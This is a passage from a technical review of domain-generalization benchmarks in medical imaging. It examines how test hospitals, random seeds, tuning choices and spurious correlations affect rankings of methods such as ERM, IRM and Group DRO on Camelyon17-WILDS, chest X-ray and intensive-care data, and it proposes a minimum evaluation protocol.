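There is more room for improvement in outlining the tumour inside the prostate. *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026) reports Dice scores of only 28 to 33 at unseen sites and 30 to 40 when all three sites are used for training, so the task is hard even without a change of hospital. Annotators at different hospitals follow different contouring rules, so the method treats each site's outlines as imperfect versions of an unknown correct outline and estimates how reliable they are. Heavy augmentation can't correct for these differences because it changes how a scan looks but keeps the annotator's decision about what counts as tumour.

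## How test hospital, tuning and random seeds change the ranking

Many leads in these comparisons are small. ERM beats Group DRO by 1.9 points on Camelyon17-WILDS, and plain meta-learning beats ERM by 0.7 points on prostate MRI. Testing at another hospital, choosing settings on different data or using other random seeds can change a score by more than that, even with the same training method. The test hospital probably matters most, but some of the main benchmarks have only one.

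### What the designers chose

| Comparison | Training hospitals | Test hospitals | Data for choosing settings | Pretrained weights | Repeats | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 3 | 1 | A fourth hospital | Banned in the general track | 10 seeds | Weak (one slide from the test hospital) |
| Camelyon17, 30 algorithms | 4 | 5, in turn | Training hospitals | Yes | 3 runs of each of 3 settings | No |
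| Chest X-rays, 8 methods | 2 | 1 | Training hospitals or a separate one | Yes | 5 searches | Two |
| eICU, 8 methods | 123, in 3 regions | 52, in 1 region | Training regions or 25 other hospitals | No | 5 searches | Two |
| M&Ms heart MRI | 3, plus 1 without outlines | 6, of which 2 supplied no training scans | Scans from every maker, including Canon scans from a test hospital | Banned | One entry per team | No |

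Benchmark designers have tended either to repeat training runs or to test at several hospitals, but not both. The WILDS rules require ten random seeds, but every model is scored at the same hospital. Liu and colleagues tested at six prostate sites but reported a single score for each, and Vo and colleagues tested mammogram models in two unseen countries, also without repeats.

Of the five comparisons in the table, only X-ray and eICU have full oracles. Without the eICU oracles, readers could not tell that the eICU split had no harmful shift.

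### What ten seeds can settle

Koh and colleagues published standard deviations over ten runs, which is enough to work out how far chance could have produced their ranking. ERM averaged 70.3% at the test hospital with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and Group DRO averaged 68.4% with 7.3. If each method has $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{6.4^2+7.3^2}{10}} \approx 3.1$$

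The same calculation for the other two methods, and for three seeds instead of ten, gives the following.

| ERM's lead over | Points | SE with 10 seeds | SE with 3 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| IRM | 6.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| CORAL | 10.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

The usual rule of thumb is to rely on a lead only if it is at least twice its standard error. Only the lead over CORAL meets this threshold with ten seeds, and none of the leads would with three, the number WILDS requires for most of its datasets.

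If ERM's true lead over Group DRO were 1.9 points, Group DRO would still come out ahead in about 27% of new experiments with ten seeds and about 37% of those with three. Reducing the standard error to half the lead would require more than 100 runs of each method.

Random seeds change the middle of a ranking more than the top or bottom. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) ranked nine methods for classifying video with sound, once for each of three seeds. The same two methods always took the top two places and the same one always came last, while most of the others changed places. Even so, the best method's lead over ERM was only 2.0 points, comparable to the standard deviation across seeds.

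The lowest ranks are stable in the medical results too. IGA was one of the two worst methods on chest X-rays and also scored lowest in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, which ran each of 28 algorithms nine times on each of five held-out tumour types. Ruling out a bad method with a benchmark is therefore easier than identifying the best one.

### Why more seeds cannot replace more hospitals

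The standard errors above describe the models' accuracy at one hospital in the Netherlands. A developer wants to know which method will do better at hospitals in general, and the lead may differ from one hospital to the next. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true lead between hospitals, and researchers test at $H$ hospitals with $n$ seeds at each, the error in the average lead is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{H} + \frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{nH}$$

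More seeds shrink only the second term. If $\tau$ is 5 points and the spread between runs is the same as for ERM and Group DRO, ten seeds per method at one hospital give a standard error of 5.9 points, and a hundred give 5.1. Splitting the ten runs across five hospitals, with two seeds at each, gives 3.8. The formula treats the hospitals as a random sample, which benchmark hospitals never are, so the real uncertainty is larger.

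A single test hospital is not enough to estimate $\tau$, but other results suggest it is not small. CORAL was 1.3 points ahead of ERM at the WILDS validation hospital and 10.8 behind at the test hospital. On the kidney injury task, VREx beat ERM by 7 points in the Swiss intensive-care data and trailed it by 15 in eICU.

### Training at each Camelyon17 hospital in turn

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained models on each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals separately and tested them on the other four. The paper is about models that adapt to unlabelled test images, but an appendix gives the scores before any adaptation. Each cell in the table gives the balanced accuracy of a ResNet-50, then that of a vision transformer (ViT). The table uses the paper's own hospital numbers, so hospital 5 may not be the WILDS test hospital.

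| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 | Tested at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 94.8 / 94.1 | 95.4 / 96.5 | 96.5 / 96.6 | 79.7 / 94.1 |
| 2 | 90.5 / 82.5 | – | 63.0 / 67.0 | 92.2 / 89.6 | 64.2 / 58.8 |
| 3 | 95.3 / 95.3 | 87.3 / 86.2 | – | 90.4 / 91.5 | 96.4 / 79.5 |
| 4 | 94.6 / 92.8 | 93.6 / 89.0 | 84.4 / 91.6 | – | 62.1 / 76.7 |
| 5 | 93.5 / 92.2 | 90.0 / 84.5 | 92.3 / 90.1 | 91.3 / 91.8 | – |
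| Average | 93.5 / 90.7 | 91.4 / 88.5 | 83.8 / 86.3 | 92.6 / 92.4 | 75.6 / 77.3 |

Scores fall by a few points when the models are tested on hospital 4, but range from 58.8% to 96.4% on hospital 5, depending on the training hospital and the network. The models' scores at their own hospitals don't predict these differences, because all ten scored between 98% and 99% on held-back patches from their training hospital.

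Performance also depends on the direction of transfer. The ResNet trained at hospital 4 scores 62.1% at hospital 5, while the one trained at hospital 5 scores 91.3% at hospital 4. The M&Ms challenge winners found a similar asymmetry between Siemens and Philips scanners.

The two networks can be treated as two competing methods. Over all 20 pairs of hospitals, the ResNet scores 87.4% and the ViT 87.0%. But the ResNet leads by about 3 points at hospitals 1 and 2, and the ViT leads by about 2 at hospitals 3 and 5. The reversals are far larger on single pairs. When hospital 5 is the test hospital, the ViT leads by 14 points if both networks train at hospital 1, but the ResNet leads by 17 if they train at hospital 3.

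Some of that is probably chance, since each figure comes from one trained model, and two single runs could easily differ by 9 points if they vary as much as the WILDS baselines do. The effect of the test hospital is harder to attribute to chance, because both networks trained at hospital 2 do badly at hospitals 3 and 5 but score about 90% at hospital 4.

Training on three or four hospitals should even out much of this variation, so the table exaggerates what a multi-hospital benchmark would show.

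### Rankings at other test sites

In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, Hanson and Jha (2026) compared model rankings across test sites using images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera. They trained 11 pretrained networks on data from one Norwegian hospital, then ranked them separately on data from that hospital, a test set from Delhi and images from two German clinics. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The Norwegian ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the German ranking but only 0.19 with the Delhi ranking. The German and Delhi rankings had a correlation of 0.26 with each other.

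The network that ranked first in Norway and Germany ranked fifth in Delhi, and its macro F1 (an average of F1 over the diagnoses) fell from 0.31 in Norway to 0.19 in Delhi. The network that ranked first in Delhi was seventh in Norway and ninth in Germany. Scores varied much less with the random seed, by about 0.01 when Hanson and Jha reran two of the networks with three seeds.

With 11 networks, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.19 is uncertain. Even between two halves of the Norwegian data, the correlation was only moderate, at 0.57. Hanson and Jha recommend reporting how stable a ranking is across several independent test sources, which seems right even if their own correlations are imprecise.

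The size of the shift may also change the ranking. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) describes tests of ERM and more than 20 other algorithms on handwritten digits with ten levels of added noise. Some algorithms did much better than ERM under heavy noise and much worse under mild noise. This matters for Camelyon17-WILDS, the X-ray benchmark and eICU because their designers all picked a test site that looked unusual or had proved hard to transfer to. A method that ranks first there could do worse than others at an ordinary hospital. Noisy digits are very different from stained tissue, though, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with hospitals graded by how much their data differ from the training data.

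### Choosing settings on a fourth hospital

When Koh and colleagues tuned ERM on Camelyon17-WILDS using patches from the training hospitals, it scored 65.8% at the test hospital (standard deviation 4.9), compared with the familiar 70.3% when they tuned it at the fourth hospital. The 4.5-point gain has a standard error of about 2.5, so it is likely but not certain to be real.

The choice of validation data changed ERM's score by more than twice its lead over Group DRO. If Koh and colleagues had tuned ERM on the training hospitals and Group DRO on the fourth hospital, Group DRO would have scored 2.6 points higher than ERM.

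It is hard to say when a validation hospital will help. On the five other WILDS datasets that allow the comparison, choosing settings on new domains improved results by at most 1.2 points, and often not at all. In DomainBed, training-domain validation worked better than leaving out domains. Koh and colleagues suggest that the WILDS datasets differ because they have many more domains, but that cannot explain the result on Camelyon17, which has only three training hospitals. On chest X-rays, most methods did worse with a separate validation hospital.

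Validating on a fourth hospital does not make the choice of run reliable either. With identical settings, ERM's accuracy varied about twice as much between seeds at the test hospital as at the validation hospital. Koh and colleagues conclude that some runs do well everywhere, but that researchers cannot identify them from the training or validation data.

Reserving a hospital for tuning also leaves less data for training, and the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of that loss. A developer with four hospitals could have trained on all four. ContriMix lost 6 points on the same slides when its developers cut the training hospitals from three to two. The fairest comparison would be between a model that uses the fourth hospital for tuning and one that uses it for training.

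### Unequal tuning, networks and augmentation

Extra tuning raises a method's best score even if the method is no better than the baseline. Suppose that every setting of a new method performs as well as ERM and that scores differ only by chance, with ERM's standard deviation of 6.4 points. The best of three runs will on average score 5.4 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 12 points above it. A researcher who reports the best test score from 20 runs of the new method and from three runs of ERM will therefore find, on average, that the new method leads by about 6.5 points.

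Choosing settings on other data and then rerunning them with new seeds removes this illusion, but the search is still unfair if some methods get more tries, since 20 tries are more likely than three to include a good learning rate. The pathology comparison of 30 algorithms used three settings per method, the X-ray comparison by Zhang and colleagues used ten, and DomainBed used 20. WILDS favoured ERM by tuning the learning rate only for it, while papers that introduce a method usually favour the new method.

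Klüttermann and colleagues measured such effects for seven algorithms that detect unusual data points in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026). The choice of settings and the number of datasets added considerably more uncertainty to the ranking than seeds or the choice of metric. Most of the algorithms came first under some benchmark designs, but choosing a favorable benchmark could not easily make a consistently poor algorithm competitive. Although the field is different, the algorithms were about as closely matched as the ones here, with average ranks between 3.4 and 4.9.

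The choice of network can matter more than the test hospital, tuning or random seed. Hanson and Jha trained all 11 networks on the same schedule, and their scores on the Norwegian data ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. On mammograms, a newer network raised ERM's AUROC by 6 to 9 points in the two unseen countries. If a paper tests its method on a newer network but copies the ERM score from an older one, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the network.

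Augmentation similarly confuses comparisons between methods. Stain jitter helps a network trained from scratch far more than it helps CLIP, so the apparent benefit of a method that includes recolouring depends on the baseline. The ranking of augmentations also varies by site. When Hanson and Jha trained 11 configurations on a second dataset, one configuration, which randomly altered each colour channel, ranked eighth on that dataset's Delhi test set and first on the German images.

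Published scores for plain ERM at the WILDS test hospital range from 63.9% in Hong's experiments to 73.3% in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*. A new method that reached 75% could therefore claim a gain of about 11 points or about 2, depending on which of these baselines it used.

### One benchmark, two sets of numbers

Results reported on the same benchmark may not come from the same test. In *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose adding noise to the parts of a patch to which a vision transformer assigns low importance. They write that they follow the official WILDS split, but their patch counts differ from the official ones.

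| Part of the data | Official split | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | 33,560 | – |
| Fourth hospital | 34,904 | 34,038 |
| Fifth hospital | 85,054 | 119,480 |
| Total | 455,954 | 455,954 |

The totals match, so the figures cover the same patches, divided differently. The fifth hospital supplied only 85,054 of them, so a test set of 119,480 must include more than 34,000 patches from other hospitals. The 119,480 figure may just be a mistake in the description. If it were the real test set size and the extra patches came from the training hospitals, the original ERM model would score about 77% instead of 70%, with no improvement to the model.

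Papers also differ in what they call "in-domain". Pei and colleagues use the term for the fourth hospital, although no training patches come from it. Their ID accuracies of 81% to 86% therefore correspond to the OOD validation column in WILDS. Comparing them with the 93.2% that WILDS reports for ID validation would wrongly suggest that the models had got worse at familiar hospitals.

Pei and colleagues took their baseline scores from an earlier paper, which reports 75.7% for IRM and 76.1% for Group DRO. WILDS reports 64.2% and 68.4% for the same two methods. Combined with IRM, their new method reaches 81.2%, which is 17 points above IRM in WILDS, 5.5 above the copied IRM score, and 3.3 above FeAT, the existing method they built on. Only the comparison with FeAT gives much information about the effect of the added noise. The standard error of that 3.3-point gain is about 1.4 points if both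 averages cover ten runs, so a modest improvement is plausible.

### A minimum protocol

Each of these failures has a fairly cheap remedy, and a comparison of training methods on multi-hospital data should include at least the following.

1. Hold out every hospital in turn and publish the score at each one. With five hospitals, two seeds at each take no more training runs than ten seeds at one.
2. Count hospitals, not patches or seeds, when judging whether a lead will carry over. If two methods are equally good, one of them will still win at all five hospitals one time in 16, and overlapping training sets make five wins weaker evidence than that.
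3. Fix the selection rule before looking at test scores and use it for every method. If the rule needs a validation hospital, also report ERM trained on that hospital's data.
4. Try the same number of settings for every method, including its learning rate, and let the weight of any penalty go low enough to turn the method back into ERM.
5. Give every method the same network, starting weights and augmentation. If the new method recolours images, run ERM on recoloured images too.
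6. Rerun the baselines instead of copying them, and report the standard error of the difference. Where runs vary as much as they do on Camelyon17-WILDS, three seeds are too few to detect even a lead of ten points.
7. Train an oracle on part of the held-out hospital's data, and score it and all the other models on the remaining patients.
8. Publish a list of the images in each part of the split, with counts by hospital, so that others can check that they are running the same test.

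## Do these benchmarks contain the shift that invariance methods address?

A comparison could follow every rule in that protocol and still be unable to show the benefit of an invariance method. IRM and VREx try to avoid relying on features that predict the label at the training hospitals but mislead at the new one. If no feature misleads at the held-out hospital, ERM should score higher because it uses every predictive feature. Several researchers argue that this explains ERM's good results on most benchmarks. Hospital data support only part of that argument. Average scores on the chest X-ray and intensive-care splits show little sign of such a harmful shift. Camelyon17-WILDS does show signs of one, yet IRM and CORAL still scored below ERM there.

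### How unreliable a spurious feature has to become

In the stain-colour example, colour predicts the correct label for 85% of training patches, and shape does so for 75% of patches at every hospital. An invariant model uses shape, so it is more accurate than a colour-based model only if colour is correct for less than 75% of patches at the held-out hospital. Colour can therefore be noticeably less reliable there than in training and still be the better cue.

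The same arithmetic predicts how ID and OOD accuracy should be related across many models. Suppose that models differ only in the share of patches, $f$, on which they follow colour instead of shape, and that colour is right with probability $q$ at the held-out hospital. Then

$$\text{ID} = 0.75 + 0.10f, \qquad \text{OOD} = 0.75 + (q - 0.75)f$$

| Colour right at the held-out hospital | Colour rule's lead over shape | As ID accuracy rises, OOD accuracy |
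|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10 points | rises |
| 80% | 5 points | rises |
| 75% | 0 points | stays the same |
| 60% | −15 points | falls |
| 10% | −65 points | falls |

On most benchmarks, the models with the best ID accuracy also do better at the held-out hospital. If a benchmark contained the shift that IRM and VREx address, we would expect those models to do worse there.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. They first converted each accuracy with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, the models fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variance in OOD accuracy for one pair of photograph collections and 98.4% for satellite images. Neural networks, logistic regression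 and nearest-neighbour classifiers mostly shared the same line. Longer training, more examples or different settings moved a model along it.

A model can lie exactly on the line and still lose a lot of accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified case in which each class is a round cloud of points. In the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor $\alpha$, their spread changes by a factor $\gamma$, and their centres also move in a random direction. When the data have many dimensions, a random direction has almost no connection with the features that a linear classifier uses, so

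$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is one half, a model with 97.7% ID accuracy has 84.1% OOD accuracy, a drop of nearly 14 points.

The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. A harmful spurious feature breaks this assumption because models learn to rely on the feature that changes.

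Camelyon17-WILDS did not follow the pattern. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 95%. The variation remained high when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs. ImageNet pretraining did not strengthen the correlation, and strong augmentation reduced the variation without eliminating it.

One possible cause of the variation in OOD accuracy is that patches from the same slide are similar, which is unrelated to spurious features. Miller and colleagues simulated this similarity with everyday photographs by making many similar copies of a few originals. This made OOD accuracy vary more, especially when the copies were in the test set.

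### Higher accuracy at three hospitals, lower at the fifth

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found that higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each. They used ten new seeds per network and retrained for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all the original networks, more passes raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

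ID accuracy varied little among these models, so the pattern was faint for some seeds. To get more variety, Teney and colleagues trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time, with a penalty that pushed the copies to rely on different features. Among these models, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of which models those studies included. When they plotted only the ERM models trained for ten passes, with all the seeds together, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Their result also fits Koh and colleagues' finding that ERM lost 4.5 points when it was tuned on the training hospitals instead of the fourth hospital. A developer who stops training at the highest ID accuracy may have trained past the stage at which the model works best on the new hospital.

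### When a benchmark is misspecified

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use accuracy on the line to test benchmarks. They call a benchmark misspecified if its test data contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation, so a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

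*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by three of the same researchers, gives one such condition in words. The link between the spurious feature and the label must either reverse in the new data or become much noisier. In the stain example, the link reverses if colour predicts the label correctly less than 50% of the time, and it is noisy enough to meet the condition if colour is correct between 50% and 75% of the time.

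Salaudeen and colleagues checked leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. ERM's success on those datasets would then be weak evidence of how invariance methods handle a misleading feature. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the study, lists the researchers' recommendations, including preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line and being wary of averages across datasets. For example, IRM's large gain on Colored MNIST almost disappeared in the DomainBed averages that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published.

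Hospital datasets give mixed results on this test. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 networks on four X-ray collections to decide whether an image shows any abnormal finding, then tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. They also held out two Camelyon17 hospitals, which they number 4 and 5. Across 944 networks, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80, so all three splits fail the test.

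The Camelyon17 result seems to contradict Miller and colleagues, possibly because the two studies used different test hospitals. Hospitals 4 and 5 supplied 129,838 and 146,722 patches, while the official WILDS validation and test hospitals supplied 34,904 and 85,054. Hospitals 4 and 5 must therefore be two of the three that WILDS uses for training. The studies also trained different sets of networks, but the choice of test hospital alone may determine whether a benchmark passes.

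The eICU regions fail for a simpler reason, because adding southern patients to the training data made no difference to accuracy in the South. For X-rays, Yang and colleagues found that AUROC in Boston predicted AUROC elsewhere well. This also resembles accuracy on the line, although they measured AUROC rather than accuracy.

### What the test can miss

A benchmark can lack accuracy on the line without containing a harmful spurious feature. In Camelyon17, the blocks of similar patches alone could scatter the scores. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines noisy data as another possible cause. One of its experiments trains networks on a version of Colored MNIST with some corrupted labels until they fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

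The opposite error is also possible. Real models differ in overall quality as well as in how much they rely on colour, and a better network may detect both colour and shape more accurately. If the differences in quality are large enough, ID and OOD accuracy will rise together even at a hospital where relying on colour does harm.

A misspecified benchmark can still be hard. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes the distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift from an earlier benchmark, OoDBench+. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation in the training data weakens or reverses. A stain that no training laboratory uses is a diversity shift, and it can greatly lower accuracy without reversing any correlation. Stain jitter addresses this by widening the range of colours in training,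 whereas IRM and VREx add no new colours. A benchmark dominated by diversity shift is therefore a fair test of whether a method helps at a new hospital, even if it is a poor test of the theory behind IRM.

Misspecification also can't explain all of ERM's wins. Among splits of real, unaltered hospital data, the official Camelyon17-WILDS split has the best evidence of a feature that helps prediction at the training hospitals but hurts it at the new one. IRM should have done better there if ERM usually wins only because the tests lack such features, but it scored 6 points below ERM in the original baselines and tied with it after better tuning and pretraining. Three training hospitals may be too few for IRM to identify the harmful feature, or the unfamiliar stain may reduce accuracy more than any misleading correlation does.

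### OODSelect: searching for the patients an average hides

A hospital's average score can hide a harmful shift that affects only some of its patients. Suppose stain colour predicts the label as well as it did in training for 90% of the patches at a new hospital, but is right only 10% of the time for the rest. Colour is still right 77.5% of the time overall, so a rule based on colour scores higher than one based on shape. Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to find groups of patches like this without knowing in advance what the patches have in common.

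They first train many varied models on the same ID data and measure each model's ID accuracy. For X-rays and slides, the networks range from AlexNet, an early image network, to recent vision transformers. They then test every model on every OOD image and record the results in a matrix $Z$, with 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Finally, they search for a set of $S$ images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Here is an invented example with three models and six images.

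| Model | ID accuracy | Images 1–2 | Images 3–4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 2 of 6 |
| B | 85% | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 of 6 |
| C | 90% | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 of 6 |

Over all six images, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. On images 5 and 6 alone, OOD accuracy falls from 100% for model A to 0% for model C.

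With tens of thousands of images, nobody can check every possible set. OODSelect therefore gives each image a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

$$\mathrm{corr}\!\left(a_{\text{ID}},\, \frac{Zs}{\sum_j s_j}\right) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation between the models' ID accuracies, $a_{\text{ID}}$, and their accuracies on the weighted images, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to the chosen number of images.

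For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 test images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). The appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, with a standard error of 0.14. The next table uses the appendix figures, which also include rank correlations. Rank correlations depend only on the order of the models, so a few extreme scores cannot have a large effect on them.

| Held-out data | All images | Correlation | Subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
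|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |

The X-ray result is the strongest. With 30,000 images, 42% of the test set, the ordinary and rank correlations are both −0.99. At hospital 5, the two correlations have opposite signs, so a small number of models probably produce the negative result. The largest subset for which both correlations fall below −0.3 has 15,000 patches at hospital 5, about a tenth of the total, and 30,000 at hospital 4, a little under a quarter.

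Even the X-ray result does not show that better models do worse on 77% of patients, because a subset can have a negative correlation when many of its images do not favour worse models. In the invented example, adding image 3 to images 5 and 6 gives a subset on which model A gets two right and models B and C get one each. The correlation is still negative, although image 3 favours the best model. In the X-ray data, the correlation weakens from −0.83 to −0.46 as the subset grows from 50,000 to 55,000 images, so some of the added images probably favour better models.

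### Would any search find such a subset?

Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models into three groups to check whether their search through 71,433 images had merely found ones that good models happened to get wrong. They used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to tune the search and the last 20% to measure the final correlation. If the search had only exploited chance errors by particular models, the negative correlation should have vanished in the last group.

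Similar networks can make the same chance errors, however, so the researchers also used different families of network for the search than for the final test. For the X-rays, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusion held.

They compared the selected subsets with random ones and with the images that models misclassified most often. The table gives the ordinary correlations.

| Held-out data and subset size | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
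|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Hospital 4, 35,000 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Hospital 5, 2,500 | −0.61 | 0.80 | −0.48 |
| Hospital 5, 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Random subsets are a weak control, because no one would expect them to reverse the trend. The most misclassified images are a more informative one. Salaudeen and colleagues write that the correlation for these images is near zero, but it ranges from clearly negative to strongly positive depending on subset size. The exact zeros reported for many small subsets probably mean that every model got every image wrong, so accuracy didn't vary between models. For large subsets, the control shows that OODSelect finds something other than hard images. It is less convincing at hospital 5, where, for subsets of 2,500 patches, the rank correlation is −0.74 for the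 most misclassified patches and +0.26 for the ones OODSelect chose.

So for X-rays the subsets are not a product of chance, but that doesn't prove that spurious features cause them. Wrong labels are another candidate. If software misread a report and labelled a healthy patient's X-ray as abnormal, a better model would disagree with the label more often, whatever its architecture. One further experiment counts against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which link images with text, without training them on the X-rays. Among these models, higher ID accuracy went with higher accuracy on the selected images, with a correlation of at least 0.94. Wrong labels should have reversed the trend for them as well. (The researchers warn that this doesn't show the models are robust, since they may have seen the public datasets before.)

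A difference in labelling practice would fit all of these results. If MIMIC-CXR counts some minor abnormality as a finding and the four training collections do not, then the better a model learns the training collections' definition, the more often it will be wrong on MIMIC-CXR patients with that abnormality. A model that never trained on those collections would not have learned their definition. As in the infiltration example, no invariance penalty could correct errors caused by this difference in labelling.

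The researchers looked for what the selected X-rays have in common. The share with no finding was almost the same as in the full set (39% against 38%), so the search had not simply picked one class. A larger share was labelled "Pleural Other", a category for less common problems of the lung's lining (68% against 61%). These figures are hard to take literally, because only 62% of all images show any finding, so nearly every abnormal image would need to have this label. The tissue patches came with too little additional information to attempt an explanation.

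OODSelect makes a good case that average performance can hide groups of patients for whom the model that performs best at familiar hospitals is a bad choice. It doesn't show that an invariance method would work better for those patients, because the networks differed in architecture, pretraining and settings, and Salaudeen and colleagues did not compare ERM with IRM, VREx or CORAL on the selected images.

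### Planting a misleading link on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating the shift themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did by adding clues to intensive-care records. Bai and colleagues, whose X-ray results appeared earlier, also built a semi-synthetic version of Camelyon17 to test their method, CIV-DG. They assigned patches to two artificial groups, then removed patches until one group was more common at two hospitals and the other at two different hospitals, leaving the tumour labels unchanged. The table gives average accuracy and worst-group accuracy over five runs.

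| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5% | 55.2% |
| SWAD | 92.5% | 67.8% |
| LISA | 92.2% | 68.9% |
| DFR | 91.9% | 69.9% |
| CIV-DG, "Random Z" control | 92.1% | 66.9% |
| CIV-DG | 93.2% | 70.5% |

ERM clearly performs worst of these methods on the worst group, by more than 11 points. CIV-DG beats DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, by 0.6 points, or about one standard error. As on X-rays, the control achieves most of CIV-DG's gain over ERM, in this case about three-quarters.

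This test also probably lacks the shift that invariance methods address. The planted link is between the artificial group and the hospital. A model would gain from recognising a hospital only if tumours were also more common at some hospitals than at others, and Bai and colleagues do not describe planting that second link. They also did not test IRM, VREx or CORAL. The experiment shows that ERM can do badly on a group while doing well on average, but it provides little evidence about invariance penalties.

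Benchmarks outside medicine give clearer evidence that deliberately added spurious correlations can change how methods rank. *Spawrious* (2023) is a collection of images whose backgrounds predict the class in training but are misleading in the test. ERM came last on it under DomainBed's tuning procedure, 7.3 points behind the best method on average. ERM's strong results on other benchmarks therefore depend partly on the kind of shift in the test.

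However, a strong planted link does not guarantee a large gain. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares methods on Colored MNIST with different amounts of training data. With 500 images, ERM scored 69.0%, IRM 72.0% and a model trained on grey images 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. The extra data raised ERM's score by 21 points, more than switching to either other method did at 500 images. The paper suggests that methods that use group or hospital information work best when the feature to be removed is simple and its link with the label changes strongly. Many subtle features changing at once are harder to remove, and this is probably closer to how hospitals differ.

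Results depend on the training domains as well as the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a further training domain to Colored MNIST. When colour and label were correlated in the same direction as in the existing training domains, but more weakly, the tested methods still did badly where the correlation was reversed. When the correlation was reversed in the added domain, their worst accuracy came much closer to their typical accuracy. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut may therefore gain more from finding one hospital where it fails than from choosing a new penalty.

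Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark with planted spurious correlations can perform poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem. For a hospital, a benchmark of real images is therefore a better guide than one of coloured digits, even though researchers have less control over what changes in it.

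One compromise is to test models on known misleading clues that occur naturally in real images. Stanford HAI describes an X-ray model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Researchers could test such a model on X-rays taken before treatment, but someone would have to label which X-rays show a tube. In their paper on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change existing correlations without researchers' involvement. But a pandemic changes the patients, the disease and the way hospitals work at the same time, so it would be harder to trace a drop in accuracy to one changed correlation than in an experiment where researchers create the correlation themselves.
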